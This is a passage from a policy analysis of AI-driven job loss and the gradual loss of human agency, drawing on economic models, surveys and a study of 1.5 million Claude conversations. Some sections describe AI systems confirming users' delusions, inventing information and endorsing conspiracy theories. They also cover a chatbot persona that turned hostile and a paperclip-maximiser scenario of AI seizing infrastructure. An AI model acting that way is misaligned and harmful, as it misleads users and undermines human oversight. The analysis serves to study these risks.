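One reply is that gradual job loss need not end so badly. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assumes that computing can eventually do all valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left to people. Wages settle at the value of the computing needed to do the same work.

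The worker in the table likewise ends up earning what a machine earns, which is 1. That is far less than the 30 she earned earlier, but the same as she would earn in a world without machines. How Restrepo's wage would compare with present wages depends on how much computing it takes to match an hour of human work. In his result, however, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because output grows with computing while the amount of human labour stays the same. In the table, labour's share ends at 10% of output with 9 machines and 1% with 99. Whether most people live well then depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. This is connected to the subject of the next section, the political leverage people lose when others no longer need their labour.

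Another reply is that people will keep some tasks. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic" jobs, in which customers want a human even though a machine could do the work, as they might with priests or judges. If a tenth of all tasks stayed human permanently, the wage in the example would be 30 with 99 machines and 86 with 999, and would keep rising towards 100. This assumes that customers will always refuse the machine, however cheap it becomes.

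The most familiar reply is that new kinds of work replace the old. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which traces employment in existing and newly founded American firms from 1978, argues that losses show up before new jobs do. New firms add jobs gradually as each group of entrants arrives, and each group keeps about 80% of the employment it starts with. The payroll evidence is therefore limited, because it covers a fixed set of mostly large firms and leaves out new businesses, where replacement jobs may appear first.

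Creating new tasks or waiting doesn't help workers if machines can do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh's conclusion follows from their assumption that every human task has a finite complexity and that machines will reach it. Someone who doubts this assumption can accept the rest of the model and still expect wages to rise.

### Where a real threshold might be

The way people become experienced is a better candidate for hysteresis. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They described the work to some managers as standard and clearly structured, and to others as needing judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new entry-level employee. The surveyed managers also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more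 for beginners than for experienced staff.

These are intentions reported on a questionnaire, and firms may act differently, but they point to a possible positive feedback loop. Beginners have traditionally learned a trade by doing its standard tasks. If AI does those tasks, fewer people gain the judgement that managers still want to pay for. The shortage of experienced staff would then give firms more reason to automate complex work as well.

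If entry to the profession with 4,000 members falls to 81 a year for ten years and then returns to 100, ten years later the profession will have 810 people with ten to twenty years' experience instead of 1,000, and nobody can go back and train the missing 190. The gap closes as the smaller groups retire, so on its own it is a long delay. It would become a second stable state only if firms had reorganised by then so that they no longer needed the missing people, or no longer knew how to train such people.

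Past shocks give some support to both possibilities. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off by about 2010. By contrast, Canadian men who graduated in a recession earned less at first, but most of the loss faded within ten years. Places seem to recover less easily than people, perhaps because people can move. Moving may help less with AI, because exposure is spread over many cities.

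### What early-warning signals could add

The statistical signals of slowing recovery are unlikely to work on labour data because the records are too short. The longest payroll series that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use runs monthly from January 2018 to June 2026. Its 102 measurements span the pandemic, and detecting even a halving of the recovery rate would take about twice as many. The question behind the Census series on AI use has also changed twice in a year.

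There is also a specific reason to expect false alarms. Let s be the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and f the share of unemployed people who find one. After a shock, unemployment returns to its usual level at the rate

r = s + f

Suppose, as an invented example, that s falls from 0.012 to 0.010 and f from 0.30 to 0.20. Then r falls from 0.312 to 0.21, and the correlation between one month's unemployment and the next rises from 0.73 to 0.81. The system has only one stable level of unemployment in each case and is not about to collapse, but an analyst would see slowing down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that hiring and separations have in fact both fallen across the American economy since 2022. The task model offers no better prospect of early warning, since a steep slope without a second regime produces no special pattern in advance.

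The remaining indicators are levels and trends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's regularly updated *Canaries dashboard* publishes employment by age and AI exposure. Other useful measures are the share of beginners among new hires and the share of firms using AI. The share of tasks that firms hand over entirely to AI is also useful, because wages in the task model peak before they fall. An official would need to watch several of these measures, because any one may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

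### Reporting rules

Existing measures on AI and jobs supply some of the working parts of planned adaptive regulation.

New York has the best-known reporting rule. State law already required employers with at least 50 full-time staff to give notice of large layoffs, and in March 2025 the state's labour department added a question to the form about whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs and, if so, whether AI was involved. According to press reports in early 2026, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the change, and none had ticked the box for technological innovation or automation. By contrast, the recruitment and redundancy firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers had publicly attributed to AI.

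Both figures are unreliable. A company may claim AI as a cause when talking to investors, who like to hear it, and deny it to a labour department. More importantly, the form records layoffs, while the evidence points to reduced hiring. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small businesses in a survey were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off. Layoff notices would miss most of that effect even if every firm answered honestly.

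A US Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would go further. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. Including unfilled vacancies would correct the main fault of the New York form. The bill went to committee and will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

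The bill would still rely on companies to judge the cause themselves. A firm that buys an AI tool, loses a client and freezes hiring in the same month could give almost any explanation for the freeze. The bill also contains no trigger, so nobody would have to act after a bad quarter.

### Triggers for support

The American Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, automatically adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefit when at least 5% of a state's insured workers are claiming and that rate is at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. Nobody has to prove why people lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate programme for workers displaced by imports, required the government to certify the cause, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

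A trigger based on outcomes avoids the argument over whether AI or remote work is responsible, and most young people who were not hired need the same help either way. But their unemployment would probably not activate the Extended Benefits trigger, which counts people claiming unemployment insurance. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed something closer to the framework in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Governments would agree in advance on measures of job displacement, expand benefits automatically when these passed set thresholds, and withdraw the extra help as conditions improved. OpenAI has a strong interest in seeming responsible, and the difficult part of its proposal is choosing the measures and thresholds.

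The payroll gap shows why. It widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months, or about 4.4 points a year. Suppose that a government will not accept a gap above 30% and needs two years to get a hiring subsidy running. It must then start at about

30 − 2 × 4.4 ≈ 21%

which is only two points above the figure for June 2026. A government that used the American Community Survey instead would have seen a gap of about 2 points open by 2024, where the payroll records showed 13, and would think it had years to spare. The law would have to name the data source as well as the threshold, and the people who lose by the choice would contest it.

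False alarms matter less if the response is cheap and easy to reverse. A temporary subsidy for hiring beginners would do some good even if remote work, rather than AI, were the cause. A heavy tax on automation would be harder to justify on present evidence, because it could slow the wage growth that the task model predicts for the early stages.

### Who owns the risk

Training beginners is a commons problem, like the shared fishing ground. Suppose a beginner costs a firm 100 in pay and supervision and does routine work worth 75, so training her costs a net 25. Once trained, she brings 60 in profit to whoever employs her, but half of all trainees move to another firm. The firm that trains her therefore expects to get 30 back, so it hires her. If AI can do the routine work cheaply, her routine work is worth only 50. The net cost of training her rises to 50 while the expected return stays at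 30, so the firm stops hiring beginners, even though the industry as a whole would still gain 60 for the 50 spent.

A levy on all employers that paid 25 towards each trainee would restore the incentive. Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their payroll for apprenticeships since 2017. Setting such a levy requires knowing roughly how large the problem is, and the numbers are disputed.

Governments divide the responsibility too. In the United States, the Census Bureau measures adoption, the Department of Labor collects unemployment data and oversees the states that pay benefits, and universities and colleges decide what to teach. None of them is responsible for making sure young people can still enter the professions. AI companies know the most about which tasks people hand over to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to rely on figures that Anthropic chose to publish. Such figures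 are useful, but a company can stop publishing them at any time.

Renn's point about divided responsibility fits this case closely. It depends less on evidence of a threshold than the Council's other ideas do, because the training problem exists whether or not wages are heading for a sudden drop. The remedy is for a legislature to give one body the authority to collect data on hiring, keep the wording of the questions the same from year to year, and start the agreed support when the data show it is needed.

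## Loss of human agency tested against the framework, 2024 to 2026

A legislature can respond to job loss from AI by collecting good data on hiring and acting on it, but only if voters and officials can still judge the figures and change the rules. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that AI may slowly erode that ability, which people also need to correct any other problem.

### Agency in a person and in a society

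A person has agency if she can judge her situation and act on what she values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition that can be applied to conversations with an AI assistant. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, push her to rank jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

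Situational disempowerment is narrower than a loss of freedom or power. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values within it is not situationally disempowered, and neither is a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS.

A society has agency if its members can together steer the institutions they live under. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this influence as a number between 0 and 1, purely as shorthand, and treats its loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. On this view dependence alone is not disempowerment. For example, a city depends entirely on its water engineers, but its voters can still change its water policy.

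A society and its members can lose agency separately. People under a dictatorship may judge their situation accurately but be unable to change it, and citizens in a free election may vote based on false beliefs.

### Kasirzadeh's two routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover.

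In the decisive route, someone builds a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, whose goal conflicts with human survival. The standard example is a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power grids because they help it make more, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

On the accumulative route, different AI systems, none of them that powerful, each do limited harm in their own area, and the harm spreads to whatever is connected to them. As these harms build up, they reinforce one another and society becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

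Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake recordings have polluted public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust what they see and hear cannot agree on a response. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

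Kasirzadeh's scenario is very close to the Council's idea of a slow-developing catastrophic risk (SDCR), because resilience declines slowly before a modest push causes a collapse. She also cites Scheffer's work on critical transitions. But the scenario is a thought experiment, and she attaches no probability to any of its steps.

One of two objections she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local shock can spread fast, but trade and travel recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

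The other objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that it calls for a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data. She leaves open which early-warning signals would show that a threshold was near. That is a large gap, because the statistical signals performed poorly even for lakes with long plankton records.

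### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter danger that requires neither a collapse nor a hostile AI. They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do their work, so they must keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because institutions have always had it.

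Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Firms make what people want because people have money, which they earn mainly by doing work that firms need. If AI did most of that work, the wages that sustain this exchange would shrink.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses its income, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

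Culture depends on people too, because an idea that badly harms those who hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read. In one small example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an erratic and sometimes hostile character called "Sydney" in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

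The most important step in the argument is that a loss in one domain weakens correction in the others. If people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing AI profits, they can still buy food, but they now depend on the state while it depends less on them. If they then ask the state to protect culture by regulating what AI may publish, it also gains power over what they know. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

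Humans can lose agency to AI without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear a rival that moves faster. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

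### Objections and replies

One objection is that institutions check one another, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Doctors, courts and voters did eventually restrict tobacco, and smoking fell sharply in many rich countries, which supports the objection. But they succeeded when people's work, votes and consent were still needed, so the case cannot show what would happen without that need.

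The comparison with oil states is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued for years that oil income hinders democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that relying on oil did not generally promote dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when the state needs its taxpayers less. However, an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, so none of these countries tests the whole argument.

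Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out the resistance that technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. He adds that Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions, so a loss that is both global and permanent would have to happen along several separate paths.

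His criticism of the models is fair, because a system with only positive feedback will always run away. But his examples show the limits of resistance. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI partly because the studios could not make new shows without them. Workers whom nobody needs have no such leverage, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They also doubt that national differences would protect people for long, since countries that hold back from AI may fall behind those that do not.

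The dispute is largely about timing. People can write protections into law if they organise while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could be enough to provoke such conflict early, and he does not promise that it would be peaceful.

### The evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues carried out the first large study of whether AI conversations undermine people's judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and had a reason to hope for reassuring results. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* and had a reason to hope for worrying ones.

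They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of "disempowerment potential". To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic published these rates for the severe level:

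| Kind of distortion | What "severe" means | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Risk was concentrated in personal matters. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate for software development was below 1%.

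Some of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs of actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% (about 720), there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), signs of a distorted action. Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it. The true numbers are probably higher, because many people would not return to tell Claude what happened.

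The rates are only rough. The larger model's ratings came within one level of a human rater's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale random guesses would do so 50 to 75% of the time. A difference of one level can also turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because severe cases are so rare, even small errors can distort the rates. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% measured for beliefs.

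Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but people who had acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. These ratings matter because companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained with Anthropic's methods to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

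In a separate sample of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have started to confide in it more. Better models may also have given people fewer simple errors to complain about, so that a larger share of the rated conversations were personal.

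The study has no comparison group, so the researchers cannot tell whether Claude misleads people more than the sources they would otherwise have used. Someone who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative might otherwise have consulted a friend, a horoscope or an online forum.

### Skill and reliance

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence on skill from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the same doctors used AI for some patients, and found adenomas in 145 of the 648 (22.4%) they examined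 without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 (734 of them with AI), so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The patients differed between the two periods too, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

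Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own beforehand. Randomised trials usually show that AI improves detection. A 2023 review of 21 trials by Cesare Hassan and colleagues put the rate at 44% with AI and 36% without. Something that lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI, such as workload or a different mix of patients, would explain the Polish figures at least as well as a loss of skill.

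Experiments on learning are stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned who used AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary version did 48% better than students without AI during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar tool. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of understanding, compared with 67% for the others.

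Reliance can also be sensible. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. In one experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If p is the chance that it is right, access to it helps on average when

25p > 15(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.375. A person who trusts a mostly accurate assistant therefore does better overall, but she also repeats its mistakes. According to *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), how people use AI depends on the agency they feel it gives them. The thumbs-up ratings suggest that this feeling is an unreliable guide.

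These studies show that some people accept bad advice, and that learners who let AI do the work often learn less. They don't measure whether electorates, regulators or parliaments have become worse at steering society. Adding up individual results would not answer that question, because every conversation with an assistant could be healthy while firms and ministries handed their decisions to other software. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions could drift even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked.

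Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two levels. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If their work then reflects their own values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture will also reflect people's values less faithfully. Nobody has tested this yet.

Lost skill could also matter to society when it affects the people who check the machines. A doctor who can no longer spot polyps unaided still knows what she values, so she is not disempowered in Sharma's sense. But a hospital needs someone who can tell when the software starts missing polyps.

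### How well the definition fits

Loss of agency clearly meets one requirement of the Council's definition, that the risk be hard to discern. Nobody measured how well societies steered themselves before AI, and there is still no agreed unit for measuring this.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a unit for one person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified form, it is

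disempowerment = value she could secure alone − value she can expect with the adviser

with both values judged by the goals she started with. If she could reach 60 alone and expects 70 with advice, the result is −10, and the advice has helped her. The calculation is clear, but it deliberately leaves out the case in which the adviser changes what she wants. That is one of the three harms Sharma and colleagues looked for. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several things, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how complex laws have become. Each is measurable in principle, though a complex law may just reflect a complex subject.

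Definitions of loss of human agency also differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups together delegated decisions, feelings of disempowerment and weakened thinking. One anonymous participant estimated a 10% chance of a catastrophic result under present policies and a 5% chance with pragmatic safeguards. These estimates are personal judgements that cannot yet be checked against measurements.

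The harm is also hard to notice because it comes with benefits. Around the Aral Sea, the people who gained from the cotton were mostly not the ones who lost the fish. With AI, the same person may save an hour and practise her judgement a little less.

There is an argument for a critical transition, but no one has observed one. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many interacting systems. This fits the Council's idea of a complex adaptive system, but not all such systems have tipping points. Kulveit and colleagues list where any thresholds lie among their open research questions, and Kasirzadeh says that setting them is beyond the scope of her article.

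The requirement of deaths or economic losses fits loss of human agency worst. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich and safe but no longer decide anything important. This would not be a catastrophe under the Council's later definition, but it could be one of the worst under its 2005 definition, which covers anything that people value.

### When the governor is part of the system

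IRGC's framework assumes that people can study a risk and respond to it without the risk impairing their judgement. Depleted fish stocks do not affect the judgement of the officials who manage them. Even when a risk causes job loss, the people affected can still vote, and statisticians can still count them. If AI erodes human agency, it affects the voters, officials and experts who would have to notice the problem.

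*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might lose agency once machines are as capable as they are. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get out of practice at making decisions, and eventually they cannot challenge AI's decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

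A toy equation shows why it matters where the governor stands. Let A be a society's agency on the scale from 0 to 1, let d be the amount it loses each year by delegating, and let people repair a share r of whatever is missing. If the repair comes from outside the system, then

dA/dt = r × (1 − A) − d

If the people doing the repair need agency themselves, the repair must also shrink with A:

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A) − d

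The table shows where agency settles if it starts high and r is 0.2.

| Yearly loss d | Governor outside the system | Governor inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.045 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.70 | 0 |

The two columns hardly differ while the loss, d, is small. Above 0.05, the society with an outside governor is only slightly worse off, while the other loses all its agency. If d rises from 0.03 to 0.06, agency takes about 43 years to fall from 0.82 to 0.18. Returning d to 0.03 before then would restore agency, but after that a larger cut is needed because of the hysteresis described earlier. Once agency has fallen to 0.1, for instance, recovery requires cutting d below 0.018.

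The numbers are invented, and the threshold exists only because the equation makes repair depend on agency. The main disagreement is about whether it does. Past societies have recovered from severe losses of agency, as Spain did after Franco's dictatorship, but those regimes still needed their people. A long decline would give a society decades to act, if people still recognised what they were losing.

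Every part of planned adaptive regulation would be hard to apply to the loss of human agency. There is no baseline, and much of the monitoring would depend on the companies that hold the data, as the Claude study did. Legislators might use AI to prepare the reviews. They would still have the legal authority to revise a rule, but it would mean little if nobody could judge the AI's advice independently. Responsibility would be at least as dispersed as in the Council's other cases.

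### AI as an aid to judgement

AI could also make the governor stronger. The Claude study is an example, since reading 1.5 million conversations at five minutes each would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. AI confirmed some users' delusions, but it can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

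Kulveit and colleagues recommend some of this themselves, including AI delegates that argue for people's interests, better forecasting tools, faster democratic procedures, and rules that require AI systems or their output to be understandable to people. But they consider limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

Whether AI helps depends partly on its design, as the Turkish students' two chatbots showed. If users prefer a chatbot that gives answers, companies may have little reason to offer one that only gives hints, so schools, employers or regulators might have to require it. An AI monitor also needs checking by someone who does not rely on it. In the Claude study, Claude models rated Claude's conversations, so any blind spot the models shared would have gone unnoticed except where human raters checked the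 results.

Aviation offers a modest precedent for keeping the people in control in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, having seen an increase in pilots' errors when flying by hand, urged airlines to have them do so more often. A hospital could likewise have its doctors perform one in ten colonoscopies without AI. At the trial detection rates of 44% with AI and 36% without, it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000 than if it always used AI. Whether the practice is worth the missed adenomas depends on how much skill it preserves, which cannot be determined from the Polish study. A ministry that had some of its officials draft and assess rules without AI would face the same choice, with even less evidence about what it would gain.
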